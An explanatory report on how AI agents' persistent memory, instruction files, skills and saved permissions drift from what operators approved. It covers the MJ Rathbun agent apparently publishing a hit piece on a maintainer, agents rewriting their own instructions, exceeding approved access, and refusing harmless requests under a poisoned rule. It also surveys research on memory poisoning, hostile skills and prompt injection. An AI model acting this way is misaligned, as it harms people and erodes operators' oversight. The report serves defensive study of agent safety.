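# Detecting gradual drift in an AI agent's persistent memory and configuration

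## What does an AI agent keep between sessions, and what counts as drift?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model pursues a task by calling tools to do things like read files, run commands and send messages, then uses the results to choose its next step. The model's weights normally stay fixed while the agent works, and the model alone retains nothing between conversations. An agent that runs for weeks therefore keeps its persistent state, which consists of notes, instructions, permissions and learned procedures, in files and databases that the surrounding software loads again for later sessions. Drift occurs when that state, or the behaviour it produces, departs from what the operator approved. It is a practical problem because agents can edit much of their own state, and many small edits can add up to a change nobody would have agreed to at the start.

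### The MJ Rathbun case

In February 2026 the GitHub account crabby-rathbun opened a pull request offering a minor speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a matplotlib maintainer, closed the request, and the account replied with a link to a blog post attacking him for it. Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, judged at the time that the account was an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal AI agents.

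The agent's operator came forward anonymously some days later, and Shambaugh reviewed the evidence in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, part of a series on his blog, The Shamblog. The operator described a "social experiment". The agent, MJ Rathbun, had its own virtual machine and accounts, and instructions to fix bugs in scientific software, blog about the work, and create and manage its own scheduled reminders. The operator sent it replies of five or ten words, such as "respond how you want". By this account, nobody ordered the attack or read it before it was published.

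The operator also published the agent's SOUL.md, the file that sets an OpenClaw agent's personality. Much of it is tame advice about being brief, funny and resourceful. Two lines stand out, "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", and the operator could not say when either was added. A commenter on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, quoted the operator's guess that they came from "configuration drift" after an early connection to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

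That guess is at least possible, because OpenClaw agents are meant to edit this file. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, the default text for a new agent, ends with "This file is yours to evolve" and a request to update it. Just above that, it instructs the agent to tell the user about any change. MJ Rathbun's copy keeps both passages. Nothing in the template enforces the instruction to tell the user, so it works only if the model follows it and the owner reads the message.

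Shambaugh gives a 75% probability that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human was posing as an AI. He describes two possible histories of the agent's SOUL.md file within the 75%, but does not split the odds between them. Either the operator wrote a combative file more or less as published, and the attack followed from negligence, or the agent rewrote the file repeatedly, in a random walk influenced by its starting text and surroundings. His evidence for operator authorship is the misspellings ("Your a scientific programming God!"), the instruction to report changes, and the operator's motive to play down their own part. His evidence for self-editing is the template's invitation to edit the file, the many lines that look machine-written, the thin supervision, and the agent's time on Moltbook. He suspects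 that the operator seeded some lines and the agent added others.

OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* suggests how such a mixture could arise. It gives owners a prompt to paste in, telling the agent to rewrite its SOUL.md with stronger opinions, mandatory brevity and permission to swear. Several of MJ Rathbun's lines match that prompt almost word for word, while "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" have no equivalent in it. The guide is undated and may have been written after the case. But an owner who pastes in a similar prompt has asked for a change without writing the new lines, and may well not recognise them a month later.

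Dated copies of the file would have narrowed this down a great deal, because they would show when each line appeared, and the session transcripts from that day would show who had asked for it. No such record has surfaced. According to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?*, the operator deleted the virtual machine and server, "rendering internal structure unrecoverable". Only the final text and the operator's word remain. The only clues to authorship are spelling and tone, which conflict within the same file.

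### The inventory of persistent state

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey covering 435 works, counts far more than memory as an agent's persistent state, including permissions, credentials, lists of open commitments and the conditions that trigger the agent to act unprompted. This state can make an agent misbehave even when its prompt is clean and its tool calls are authorised. For example, a stored preference can silently fix the arguments of a tool call, and a summary from months ago can override fresh evidence because the search ranks it higher. Much safety reasoning does not cover these cases because it assumes the episodic arrangement that the survey describes as usual, in which an agent takes a task, finishes it and resets.

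OpenClaw is a useful example because it keeps much of this in plain text. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it was the most widely deployed personal agent of early 2026, with over 220,000 instances. Hermes, an agent platform from Nous Research, also reads a SOUL.md at the start of a session and puts it first in the system prompt, the text a model receives before any conversation.

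| Part of the state | Where OpenClaw keeps it | Who can write to it | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | MEMORY.md and one log file per day | Agent, owner | MEMORY.md at the start of private sessions; recent logs at the start, older ones on search |
| Instruction files | SOUL.md, AGENTS.md, IDENTITY.md, USER.md | Agent, owner | Start of every session |
| Settings and grants | Configuration, credentials and databases outside the workspace | Owner, OpenClaw's own software, and the agent if no sandbox stops it | When the software starts or checks an action |
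| Skills | Skill folders inside and outside the workspace | Owner, agent, outside authors whose skills either one installs | Descriptions when the agent chooses a skill; scripts when it runs one |
| Tool servers | Connection details in the settings; the tools stay on the server | Owner adds the connection; whoever runs the server controls the tools | When the agent connects and fetches the list of tools |
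| Scheduled tasks | HEARTBEAT.md and timer entries | Agent, owner | On the timer, with nobody present |

Memory holds facts, preferences, decisions and past solutions. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, an account by a Northeastern University research group that runs several of these agents, describes how an agent writes raw notes in a daily log, then periodically reviews the logs and adds what seems important to MEMORY.md. The agent therefore chooses what it will later treat as established. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*, the official description of the files, limits MEMORY.md to private sessions, so the same agent can work from different memory in a group chat. By default, OpenClaw also cuts each file off at 20,000 characters when loading it. As a file grows, the model may therefore stop seeing some of its text even if nobody has deleted any.

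Instruction files define the agent's identity and how it should act. SOUL.md covers persona and limits, AGENTS.md covers operating rules, and USER.md describes the owner. (Coding agents have equivalents, such as CLAUDE.md in Anthropic's Claude Code.) These files can depend on one another. In the setup that Bau Lab describes, the software inserts AGENTS.md automatically, and the agent then reads SOUL.md and MEMORY.md because of instructions in AGENTS.md. Editing one line in AGENTS.md could therefore stop the agent from reading the other files.

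Settings are stored elsewhere. They include the choice of model, the credentials for outside accounts, and grants, which are stored permissions that let an action run without asking the user again. Grants are as durable as notes. When an owner moves an agent from OpenClaw to Hermes, the migration tool from Nous Research copies the approved command patterns, so approvals given on OpenClaw still apply on Hermes. A grant can also remain in force after the job that justified it is finished.

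OpenClaw recommends, but doesn't require, that owners keep the workspace under git, a version-control program that stores dated copies of files. It also tells them to leave the configuration, credentials and centrally managed skills out of that repository. This sensibly keeps passwords out, but it leaves the owner with a history of what the agent read and no comparable history of what it was allowed to do. The workspace is also only the default working directory, so unless the owner turns on sandboxing, the agent's tools can reach other parts of the machine, including its settings.

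A skill is a stored procedure that the agent can reuse. *VeriGrey* (2026) describes an OpenClaw skill as a script paired with a plain-language description, which the agent uses to choose among skills. The paper also warns that anyone can upload a skill to ClawHub, the public exchange, and that an agent can add skills to itself. Name collisions are another risk. A skill in the workspace takes precedence over a bundled skill of the same name, so a new skill can override one the owner already trusted.

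Tool servers are programs, often run by third parties, that offer tools to an agent through a common interface, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The owner's machine stores the connection, while whoever runs the server keeps the tools and their descriptions.

Scheduled tasks matter because they make an agent act on stored text while nobody is watching. An OpenClaw "heartbeat" wakes the agent about every half hour, and timer entries ("cron" jobs) start particular tasks. The agent can usually set these up itself. The sample OpenClaw system prompt in *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) lists a cron tool alongside tools for editing files, running commands and using memory. Moltbook used the heartbeat to reach its users' agents. *Form Without Function* (2026), a study of the network, reproduces the instruction in Moltbook's skill to add a recurring entry to HEARTBEAT.md. The agent then fetched a second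 file from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and followed whatever instructions it found there, so one line in a local file gave an outside website ongoing influence over what the agent did.

The table's column on who can write is, if anything, too simple. *Autoreflection* (2026), a study of early OpenClaw agents, lists four sources of revisions: the agent, its subagents (helpers it starts for parts of a task), the human owner, and an attacker who steers the agent through prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in text the agent reads). The agent still makes the edit when an attacker is steering it, so the owner can't tell from a log entry reading "agent changed MEMORY.md" who initiated the change.

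### Capability, identity and knowledge

Wang and colleagues sort OpenClaw's files into three categories by function. Capability (the skills) is what the agent can do. Identity (SOUL.md, IDENTITY.md, USER.md and AGENTS.md) is who the agent is, how it behaves and whom it trusts. Knowledge (MEMORY.md) is what the agent takes to be true.

The division is useful because the three kinds of content affect behaviour in different ways. In one of the team's tests, a false note in MEMORY.md recorded a habit of issuing refunds. When later asked for "the usual refund pass", the agent refunded customers in bulk without asking. In another, the agent mistook a web address planted in USER.md for the owner's backup location and uploaded credentials to it. The agent could still recognise that credentials were sensitive, but it treated the destination as authorised. In a third, the team hid a delete command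 inside the script of a working skill. The model never had to read the script, so it did not evaluate the command.

The team ran 12 harmful scenarios on a live OpenClaw installation with four models from early 2026, counting a success only when the agent acted without stopping to ask. With clean files, the harmful action went through in 24.6% of cases on average. Planted content raised this to 64.3% for identity, 68.3% for capability and 74.4% for knowledge. The difference between routes was clearest in Claude Opus 4.6, the most resistant model, which acted on hostile text in a skill's description 3.3% of the time but ran hostile scripts every time. Newer models may do better on the text. The scripts are an architectural problem, and a more discerning model does not help unless something makes it read a script before running it.

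These were deliberate attacks, so the figures don't measure how often ordinary drift occurs. They do show that changing a few lines can change what an agent does in a later session. The taxonomy is also narrower than the inventory above, because its file mapping omits settings, grants, tool-server connections and schedules. An operator who watched only the taxonomy's three groups would miss much of what determines an agent's reach.

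### What counts as drift

Drift is defined relative to approval, so whether MJ Rathbun's file drifted depends on who wrote the combative lines. If the operator wrote them, the file still matched what the operator had accepted, and the attack came from a bad configuration. If the agent wrote them unprompted, the file drifted. The text is identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires an approved baseline, which is a recorded version that a responsible person last reviewed and accepted.

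Other writers measure drift from different starting points, which causes some confusion. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) defines memory drift as departure from the truth, for example when an agent summarises its own summaries until the detail is lost. It uses "procedural drift" for skills that become fixed around a poor workaround, and "goal drift" for behaviour that moves away from the original instructions as biases build up in memory. An update can make memory more accurate and still move it away from the last version anyone reviewed, as when an agent records its owner's new address.

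A single hostile skill can alter an agent in seconds. Gradual drift takes many small changes and is harder to see, because each one can pass inspection. Suppose the rule "ask before posting in public" becomes "ask before posting anything sensitive", then "post routine updates without asking", then "handle public replies yourself". A reviewer who compares each version only with the one before it might accept all three edits, but would probably have refused the last version if it had come first. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) calls this compositional drift, meaning locally reasonable updates that add up to a course of behaviour nobody explicitly authorised. Tallam argues from how self-modifying agents are built that this, rather than abrupt misalignment, is the main way they fail, but he gives no count of real failures.

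Tallam writes total drift between two dates as a weighted sum, D = Σ αᵢdᵢ, where dᵢ is the distance that one layer of the agent (such as its self-description or its memory) has moved and αᵢ is that layer's weight for safety. The operator sees only part of the system and so measures a smaller quantity, the observable drift. Problems arise when D grows much faster than observable drift. The formula doesn't specify how to do the hard parts, which are measuring the distance between two memories and choosing the weights.

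An agent's memory can change slowly by accident or because a patient attacker is altering it, so speed alone doesn't identify the cause. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026) distinguishes memory poisoning, in which an attacker gets false or hostile content stored, from context drift, in which imperfect records accumulate until the agent strays from its task without an attacker's involvement. In its example of poisoning, a fabricated policy rule made the agent refuse harmless requests in later sessions. A careless summary could in principle leave the same rule behind. The stored sentence might be identical in both cases, even though poisoning would require closing the attacker's way in and drift would require better note-keeping.

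A change in an agent's stored state doesn't always affect its behaviour, and its behaviour can go wrong even when the stored state is correct. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) uses "state drift" for an agent that has the current fact in front of it but acts on an old version. Comparing files would not detect this kind of drift.

Tallam tested whether restoring an agent's self-description file also restores its behaviour. He changed the description from careful to decisive, let the agent build up memory from users who rewarded speed and confidence, and then restored the original description but left the memory in place. A second model scored how strongly the answers to five high-stakes tasks showed the decisive style. The unedited agent scored 2.0, the edited one 7.0 and the restored one 5.4. The restored agent therefore kept about two thirds of the shift, (5.4 − 2.0)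 / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68.

The experiment is small, with five tasks and one model family. It also didn't test an agent with the original description and the same speed-loving users, so we can't tell how much of the remaining shift came from the edited file and how much from users asking for quick answers. Either way, the practical point for an operator is that the agent did not behave like the original even though its SOUL.md matched the original exactly.

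### Why change alone is not a fault

People run persistent agents because they want the agents to change. When Bau Lab's agents needed email, they installed and configured a mail bridge, then wrote down the steps to repeat after a restart. When a restart wiped out some browser components, they reinstalled them and added a startup script. In Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson*, a user found that the agent had left most of its stock SOUL.md unchanged and added a short section on what it had learned. Each of these changes would show up as a difference from the baseline, but most owners would welcome them. The distinction between welcome and unwelcome changes is not always clear. One Bau Lab agent used its new email account to write to everyone in the lab until somebody told it to stop.

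Wang and colleagues tested the effect of treating every change as suspect by instructing the agent to show the owner any lasting change to its memory or identity files and wait for approval before writing it. The success rate of hostile edits fell from 87.0% to 5.0% on average. The rate for legitimate updates, such as noting a refund policy or a contact's details, fell from 100% to 13.2% at best, and to under 1% with two of the four models. Some of that drop probably reflects agents waiting for approval, as instructed, rather than refusing. Even so, the agents held back harmless notes almost as often as hostile ones, and an alarm that went off at every edit would still leave the owner to sort the hostile edits from the harmless ones.

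## How can ordinary use change an agent's goals?

Most of the edits that would set off such an alarm come from routine work. An agent summarises a conversation, saves a solution that worked, or notes what its owner likes, and any of these can change its behaviour weeks later with no attacker involved. It is harder to establish whether the agent's goal has changed, because a goal is what an agent tries to bring about across many situations, and nobody can read that directly from a memory file. Researchers therefore measure behaviour, such as refusals, refunds or the settings on a tool call. Behaviour is weaker evidence of a goal change, because an agent that gives refunds may be pursuing good ratings or may just be copying the last few examples in its notes.

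### Summaries that lose their conditions

Agents save space by consolidating memory, which means a model rewrites raw notes as shorter, more general ones. The next rewrite often starts from the last summary rather than the original conversation, so a lost detail tends to stay lost. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* gives the example of a user who says "I like mild spicy food". Two rewrites later, the memory reads "loves very spicy food", and the agent suggests ghost pepper wings.

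The same could happen to a note about work. In an invented example, a shop owner called Dana has an agent that sends out her newsletter and tidies its notes once a week.

| Version | Note in memory | What the rewrite lost |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Dana would probably be fine skipping legal review of the March newsletter, since only the opening hours changed. Check with her before sending. | |
| Rewrite 1 | Dana is fine skipping legal review of the March newsletter, since only the opening hours changed. Check before sending. | Her uncertainty |
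| Rewrite 2 | Dana is fine skipping legal review of newsletters with minor changes. Check before sending. | The single occasion |
| Rewrite 3 | Dana prefers to skip legal review of newsletters. | The limit to minor changes, and the check |
| Rewrite 4 | Send mailings without legal review. | Dana herself, and the limit to newsletters |

Each version is an acceptable summary of the one above it. But under the last version, the agent could send out a competition whose terms no lawyer has seen, and the text includes no instruction to ask Dana first.

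Experiments provide evidence for each kind of loss. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, followed memories through repeated rewriting by two mid-sized open models, and counted how often a memory misstated whether something was planned, uncertain or done. Between the first writing of the memory and the fourth round, the rate rose from 15.8% to 78.1% with Gemma and from 12.0% to 92.6% with Qwen. Errors about when an event happened rose almost as steeply. In one unedited case, a user who "aspires" to set up a sports academy became one who "is actively building" it. Liu and Zhao call the trend descriptive, because the set of memories and the writing model's settings also varied between rounds, so rewriting may not account for the whole rise.

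Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, more cleanly isolated the effect of rewriting. They took 19 abstract grid puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve every time without memory, gave it the correct solutions, and had it write lessons for itself. Its accuracy on those puzzles fell to 52.6% by the tenth round when it revised the lessons after each puzzle, but stayed at 100% when it wrote them from all 19 solutions at once. The solutions were identical in both cases, so the repeated revision caused the drop.

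Some of the damage came from lessons losing their preconditions. In a simulated household, lessons about picking up and placing an object misled the agent on a similar task where it had to clean the object first. Of the steps tested in isolation, rewriting entries in place did the most harm. In a separate test on new puzzles, GPT-5.4 scored 43.2% with in-place rewriting, 70.0% when it could only add new lessons without seeing the old ones, and 76.6% with the raw records. GPT-5.5, a stronger model with full control over its own memory, also got worse. It peaked at 80% and then fell to 68%, below the 78% it scored with no memory. These failures of competence are weak evidence about goals by themselves, but losing a lesson's preconditions is the same kind of error as losing the limits on Dana's preference.

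If each rewrite of a memory summary adds an error of at most ε, T rewrites can add up to T·ε. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* proposes correcting the summary against an untouched log every N rewrites, which would cap the accumulated error at roughly N·ε, plus whatever error the correction leaves behind. The proposal is untested, and it assumes that the error per rewrite stays bounded. Zhang and colleagues found that earlier bad lessons distort later ones, so ε may grow between corrections.

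The last rewrite of Dana's note also hides who said what. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 350 pairs of customer-service histories. In one history of each pair, the user stated a claim directly. In the other, the same claim came from a source that could not authorise it, such as the assistant's own suggestion or a third-party report, and the user never adopted it. The team ran the pairs through seven models and seven sets of memory-writing instructions, most of them adapted from popular memory systems. In 48 of the 49 combinations, the memory at least sometimes gave the unapproved claim more authority than its source allowed, for example by recording a suggestion as the user's decision.

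This happened in an average of 17.8% of the unapproved cases, ranging from 5.2% with GPT-5.5 to 30.4% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average understates the problem because the models kept the unapproved claim in memory in only 26.0% of cases. About two thirds of the claims they kept (17.8 / 26.0 = 0.68) therefore gained authority when stored. When the team then gave agents memories with no sign of their source, the agents took the unauthorised action 50.3% of the time. An instruction to preserve who made the claim and whether the user endorsed it reduced how often claims gained authority from 55.8% to 9.9% in tests where the models had to keep the claim.

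### Learning from whatever earned a good rating

Many agents store past episodes with ratings of how well they went, then retrieve similar episodes when a new request arrives. Each rating reflects what pleased the person who gave it. When customers give the ratings, for example, they reflect how much a customer liked getting a refund but not what it cost the company.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, built 40 test cases of this problem in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent a short history of actions and feedback, followed by a new request. None of the seven models behaved unsafely without memory, but the unsafe rate averaged 71.8% when the histories were loaded. Service agents offered refunds that nobody had asked for. A medical agent whose history favoured reassurance told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. Gemini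 2.5 Pro was the most susceptible model and GPT-5 the least.

The researchers wrote those histories by hand, so they also let one agent, running on Qwen2.5-72B, build up its own history over 100 simulated customer conversations. It stayed stable until between rounds 50 and 60, when it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 its behaviour on the test requests had collapsed. An operator watching for gradual decline would have seen none before that. This was a single scenario with ten test requests, so it gives no reason to expect other agents to break at a similar point.

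The published results don't show whether the agent had adopted high ratings as a goal or had merely picked up a habit of giving refunds. A better test would put it in a situation where refunds lower the rating. An agent that pursued ratings would stop giving refunds, while one acting from habit would continue. The two need different repairs because deleting the refund episodes might remove a habit, but an agent that pursued ratings might then look for another way to please the customer.

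The stored material doesn't have to mention anything harmful, either. In another of the team's experiments, a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds fixing ordinary software bugs and distilling strategies from them. The team then asked it for harmful code. Without memory, the agent refused 99.4% of these requests and produced working harmful code for 0.6%. With its strategies loaded, it refused 54.4% and produced working harmful code for 20.6%. Because the baseline had no memory at all, some of the drop in refusals may come from filling the prompt with coding advice of any kind.

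Shao and colleagues saw a similar effect in workflows, which are stored sequences of steps an agent follows. They let an optimiser adjust a workflow for 20 iterations to improve its scores on programming problems. The resulting workflow, which looked harmless, made three independent attempts at an answer and then picked the best. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the rate of harmful responses rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The final step tended to choose the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request was often the most harmful one.

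Short instructions reduced the unsafe behavior somewhat. Telling agents to treat memories as references, not rules, cut the unsafe rate in the 40 cases from 71.8% to 51.4%. The same instruction brought the coding agent's refusals back up to 66.9% and its harmful rate down to 13.1%. A safety reminder in the workflow's final step lowered the workflow's harmful rate only from 83.1% to 77.5%.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 40-case test on 11 newer models. The table gives the average unsafe rate across all 11.

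| Field | No memory | With stored episodes | With stored episodes and a warning prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48% | 81% | 54% |
| Customer service | 1% | 89% | 80% |
| Medicine | 0% | 64% | 55% |
| Finance | 1% | 32% | 24% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% in every cell, so the failure is not universal. The other ten models all reached 90% or 100% in customer service. The warning had inconsistent effects. With it, GPT-5.2 dropped from 100% to 0% in sales but stayed at 100% in customer service, while two other models did worse in sales. The sales results are weaker evidence than the rest because the models were already unsafe about half the time with no memory.

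This replication comes from the same laboratory, Shanghai AI Laboratory, with overlapping authors and the same design. It shows the effect carries over to newer models, but the histories are still short and selected to reward a shortcut. In an ordinary service agent with thousands of mixed episodes, good episodes might dilute the bad ones, or the agent might retrieve exactly the bad ones whenever a customer complains.

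### Tools and skills that agents write for themselves

An agent that writes a small program for one task will often save it as a tool for later tasks. Shao and colleagues tested the safety of this reuse with 25 pairs of tasks. In one pair, the agent first built a tool to unpack an archive into a folder, then received an archive that could contain a file path designed to overwrite something elsewhere on the machine. Across eight models, the second task ended unsafely 65.5% of the time on average, ranging from 56% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% with GPT-4o. In slightly more than half of those failures, the saved tool had a flaw. In the rest, the tool was sound but the agent skipped checks that the new task needed, so reviewing the tool's code would not have revealed the problem.

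In the follow-up, Liu and colleagues found unsafe reuse in 24% to 56% of cases. They report a rate of 0% before agents could save tools, but it had to be zero because the measure counts only the reuse of a saved tool. A safety reminder cut Gemini 3 Pro's rate from 56% to 16% and left Claude Sonnet 4.5's at 40%, while Kimi K2's rose from 40% to 52% with the reminder. None of this suggests that an agent's goals have changed, since the unsafe reuse comes from an agent storing careless work and then relying on it.

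A saved skill can also preserve a whole unsafe procedure. In an example from *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a user asks a coding agent to set up a Git hook, a script that runs automatically when someone works on the code. The hook sends local environment files, which often contain passwords, to an outside team address, and the user asks the agent to save this as the standard convention. Many tasks later, someone asks only for the standard hooks on a new copy of the project, and the agent installs one that sends the files to that address.

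To measure this, the team cleared everything between tasks except the skill library, so any change in later behaviour had to come from a skill. They tested Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw, all running MiniMax-M2.7, with several methods for learning skills, in 21 combinations. Each run had 18 learning tasks followed by three harmless tasks in a new session. The agents wrote unsafe skills in all 21 combinations, retrieved them in the new session in 19, and caused harm there in 15. Learning also made the agents more useful in 15 of the 21 combinations, so an operator who tracked only completed work could easily have mistaken the change for an improvement.

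However, half of the learning tasks were deliberately malicious, which is far from ordinary use. When the team replaced them with harmless ones, average harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. That is reassuring for agents that only do safe work, but in two combinations the team studied more closely, harm was already 16.0% with no malicious tasks and rose to 35.3% after just three. Some set-ups may therefore become harmful without malicious tasks, even though the average is low.

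Mao and colleagues also built a safeguard, SafeEvolve, which removes unsafe steps when the agent writes a skill and retires skills that later lead to harm. On OpenClaw, it cut new-session harm from 21.3% to 4.0%, but completed work in that session fell by 12.7 percentage points. With a version that tested repaired skills on harmless tasks before accepting them, completed work fell by only 1.3 points and harm was 5.3%.

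### Preferences that leak into unrelated work

Agents also apply accurate memories to unrelated tasks. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studies how notes about a user's private life affect an agent doing professional work. In one example, an agent has a note that the user likes to skim novels. When it has to merge a large product catalogue into a live system, it sets the validation mode to "quick", although the job calls for "comprehensive".

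The MemDrift benchmark has 105 scenarios, three for each pairing of five traits (impatience, thrift, a taste for simplicity, comfort with risk, and self-reliance) with seven professional fields. Each scenario includes one tool, a request, and two matched sets of five or six memories. One set expresses the trait and the other is neutral, and neither gives the agent a good reason to change how it does the job. Each model attempted each scenario five times with no memories, five times with the neutral set, and five times with the set that expresses the trait.

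The team scored only the settings that mattered for performance, safety, security or regulation. If a tool call has P such settings and D of them are worse than they were without memories, the degradation rate is r = D/P. Tool-drift is the rate with biased memories minus the rate with neutral ones, which removes any effect of simply having memories in the prompt. The team scored the settings with a fixed rule rather than another model.

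Across eight models, the degradation rate was 0.38 to 0.83 with biased memories and 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral ones. The effect persisted when three common memory frameworks stored and retrieved the preferences from simulated conversations. The frameworks often dropped the personal context and kept the preference as a general directive, much as the rewrites did with Dana's note.

These numbers are worst cases, because the team revised each scenario over up to four attempts to produce as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2. The team does not claim to measure how often drift happens to real users. To test how much the drift depended on memories written to fit the task, they swapped memories between scenarios with the same trait, so that the memories no longer shared any wording with the request or the tool's options. Drift fell to 85% of its original level in Gemini 3.1 Pro and to 41% in GPT-5.4,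 so more than half of GPT-5.4's drift depended on the tailored memories.

Real tools have vulnerable settings of this kind. The team scanned 6,062 tools on 288 MCP servers and flagged 608 of them. They then tried to induce drift with 50 flagged and 50 unflagged tools, using copies of the tool descriptions so that no real action took place. They succeeded with 42 of the flagged tools and 3 of the unflagged ones. In one test with GitLab, a service for hosting code, the agent switched a project from private to public, which would have exposed a codebase subject to health-privacy law.

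The study also comes closer than the others to showing what changes inside the model. In Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers recorded the internal activity that appears when a prompt explicitly tells the model to have a trait, such as impatience. Memories of an impatient user shifted the activity in the same direction. When the researchers reversed this shift, the model chose the correct setting in 49 of 66 calls that had drifted. The model therefore seems to treat a stray fact about the user partly as an instruction. This is evidence of a change beyond the model's output, but it covers only one open model at the moment of one decision and falls well short of showing a lasting goal.

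Neither of the team's defences was adequate. A prompt telling GPT-5.4 to judge each memory's relevance and ignore the irrelevant ones lowered its degradation rate from 0.50 to 0.33, still far above the neutral 0.07. A separate filter, in which a small model discards memories unrelated to the request, removed every biased memory in MemDrift, but that test was easy because the benchmark keeps private life and work strictly apart. Harder cases require inferences, such as that a user who follows the philosopher Peter Singer's ethics probably wants vegetarian meals. On 50 of these, the filter kept only 61.0% of the relevant memories and let through 10.3% of the irrelevant ones. An owner who turned on such a filter would lose much of the personalisation that memory is meant to provide.

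Each test used a single request and a single tool. In longer work, an agent might notice a bad setting when something fails, or it might save the result as a success and repeat it.

### Edits to the agent's own instructions

An agent can change its goals most directly by editing the file that describes its purpose. This may have happened in the MJ Rathbun case, but nobody can confirm it without dated copies of the file.

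To observe the process under controlled conditions, Liu and colleagues ran OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for 48 hours, using four models and three starting versions of SOUL.md, from trusting to highly cautious. How much the agents rewrote themselves depended heavily on the model. MiniMax-M2.1 actively edited its SOUL.md, while weaker models read the posts and left the file unchanged. Agents that started with the most cautious version mostly kept it as it was. The agents also saved what they learned in new notes, logs, skill files and changes to Python code, so watching SOUL.md alone would have missed much of it.

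The team then gave all four models the SOUL.md that a MiniMax-M2.1 agent had rewritten from the middle version, and tried 30 prompt-injection attacks on each. None of the models became easier to attack. The success rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3% for Qwen3-32B, the weakest of the four, and from 3.3% to zero for MiniMax-M2.1, a difference of one attack. The researchers suggest that the agents became more cautious because of what they read, since 34 of the 100 most popular posts on Moltbook at the time were about safety. Two days on a forum focused on other topics might have had a different effect.

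Testing whether an agent resists hijacking also checks only a small part of how its goals have changed. A file that tells an agent never to back down could make the agent harder to hijack but also lead it to attack a maintainer who closes its pull request.

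## How does an agent's access grow without anyone deciding it?

An agent can become more dangerous even if its goals stay the same, because its access grows with use. Its owner might approve a command one day, install a skill the next week and later connect a mail account. The owner makes each decision for the task at hand, but the software often keeps the permission afterward, so the agent accumulates a combination of permissions that nobody approved as a whole.

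### From one approval to a standing rule

A coding agent usually asks before running a command. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code shows a typical prompt for `npm test`, which runs a project's tests. The user can answer "Yes", or choose an option that also stops the agent from asking about `npm test *`, where the asterisk matches any further text. That option saves a rule that applies to every later session in that repository. Approving several commands chained together can save up to five rules. Permission to edit files, by contrast, lasts only until the session ends.

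How much a saved rule later allows depends on which parts of the approved command it records. *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) bases this finding on the source code of eight coding agents. Four of them turn approvals into lasting rules, and the other four keep settings, session-only approvals or refusals instead. Suppose a user of each rule-saving agent approves `python3 runner.py --quick` and asks not to be prompted again.

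| Agent | What the rule records | What then runs without a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Goose | The tool (the shell, which runs commands) | Any shell command |
| Gemini CLI | The program, `python3` | Any Python script |
| Codex | The opening words, such as `python3 runner.py` | That script with any options |
| OpenCode | The exact command | The same command in the same project |

In all four cases, the user sees one specific command, so they can easily miss how broad the rule is. In Gemini CLI, approving `chmod 644 note.txt`, which changes the access settings of a single file, saves a rule for every `chmod` command. According to *Policy engine*, in Google's Gemini CLI documentation, "Allow for all future sessions" also covers any approval mode more permissive than the current one. The goose page *Managing Tool Permissions* recommends "Always Allow" for safe, read-only tools and a prompt for system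 commands, but a user tired of shell prompts can still choose to always allow the shell.

Codex rules are narrower but apply across projects. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, Codex saves approvals in a user-level file, not a project file, and a matching command then runs outside the sandbox. The saved rule doesn't record the task or project that prompted it. OpenAI provides an optional justification field and advises users to check the suggested prefix before accepting it. Users who leave the field empty may find the rule months later and not know whether anything still depends on it.

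### Measuring what old approvals let through

Zhang and colleagues call permission that outlives its original reason residual authority. To measure how quickly it builds up, they define conditional history exposure, the share of actions that would need approval in a fresh installation but run silently after h harmless tasks:

CHE(h) = Pr[allowed after h tasks | not allowed in a fresh state]

If 50 of an agent's future commands would trigger an approval prompt in a fresh installation, and 6 of those now run without one, exposure is 6/50 = 0.12. Commands that never needed approval don't count.

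The team built up approvals from tasks in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line exercises, then tested them on actions from outside that history. Goose reached 1.00 after a single task because one shell approval covers every later shell command. Gemini CLI rose from 0.12 after one task to 0.44 after two and 0.84 after 64. Codex and OpenCode rose slowly, ending at 0.12 and 0.11.

Codex and OpenCode had surprisingly similar exposure, given that a rule for a command's opening words should allow more than a rule for the exact command. Exposure also depends on how much future work resembles past work, and on these tasks the extra breadth rarely mattered. The gap might be much wider for an owner whose agent runs the same script every day with different options. The measure also treats all commands alike, so a low figure could still include the one command that deletes a database. These histories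 consist of saved approvals, so someone who always answers a plain "Yes" accumulates none, but has to answer the same question again.

### The same attempts with fewer prompts

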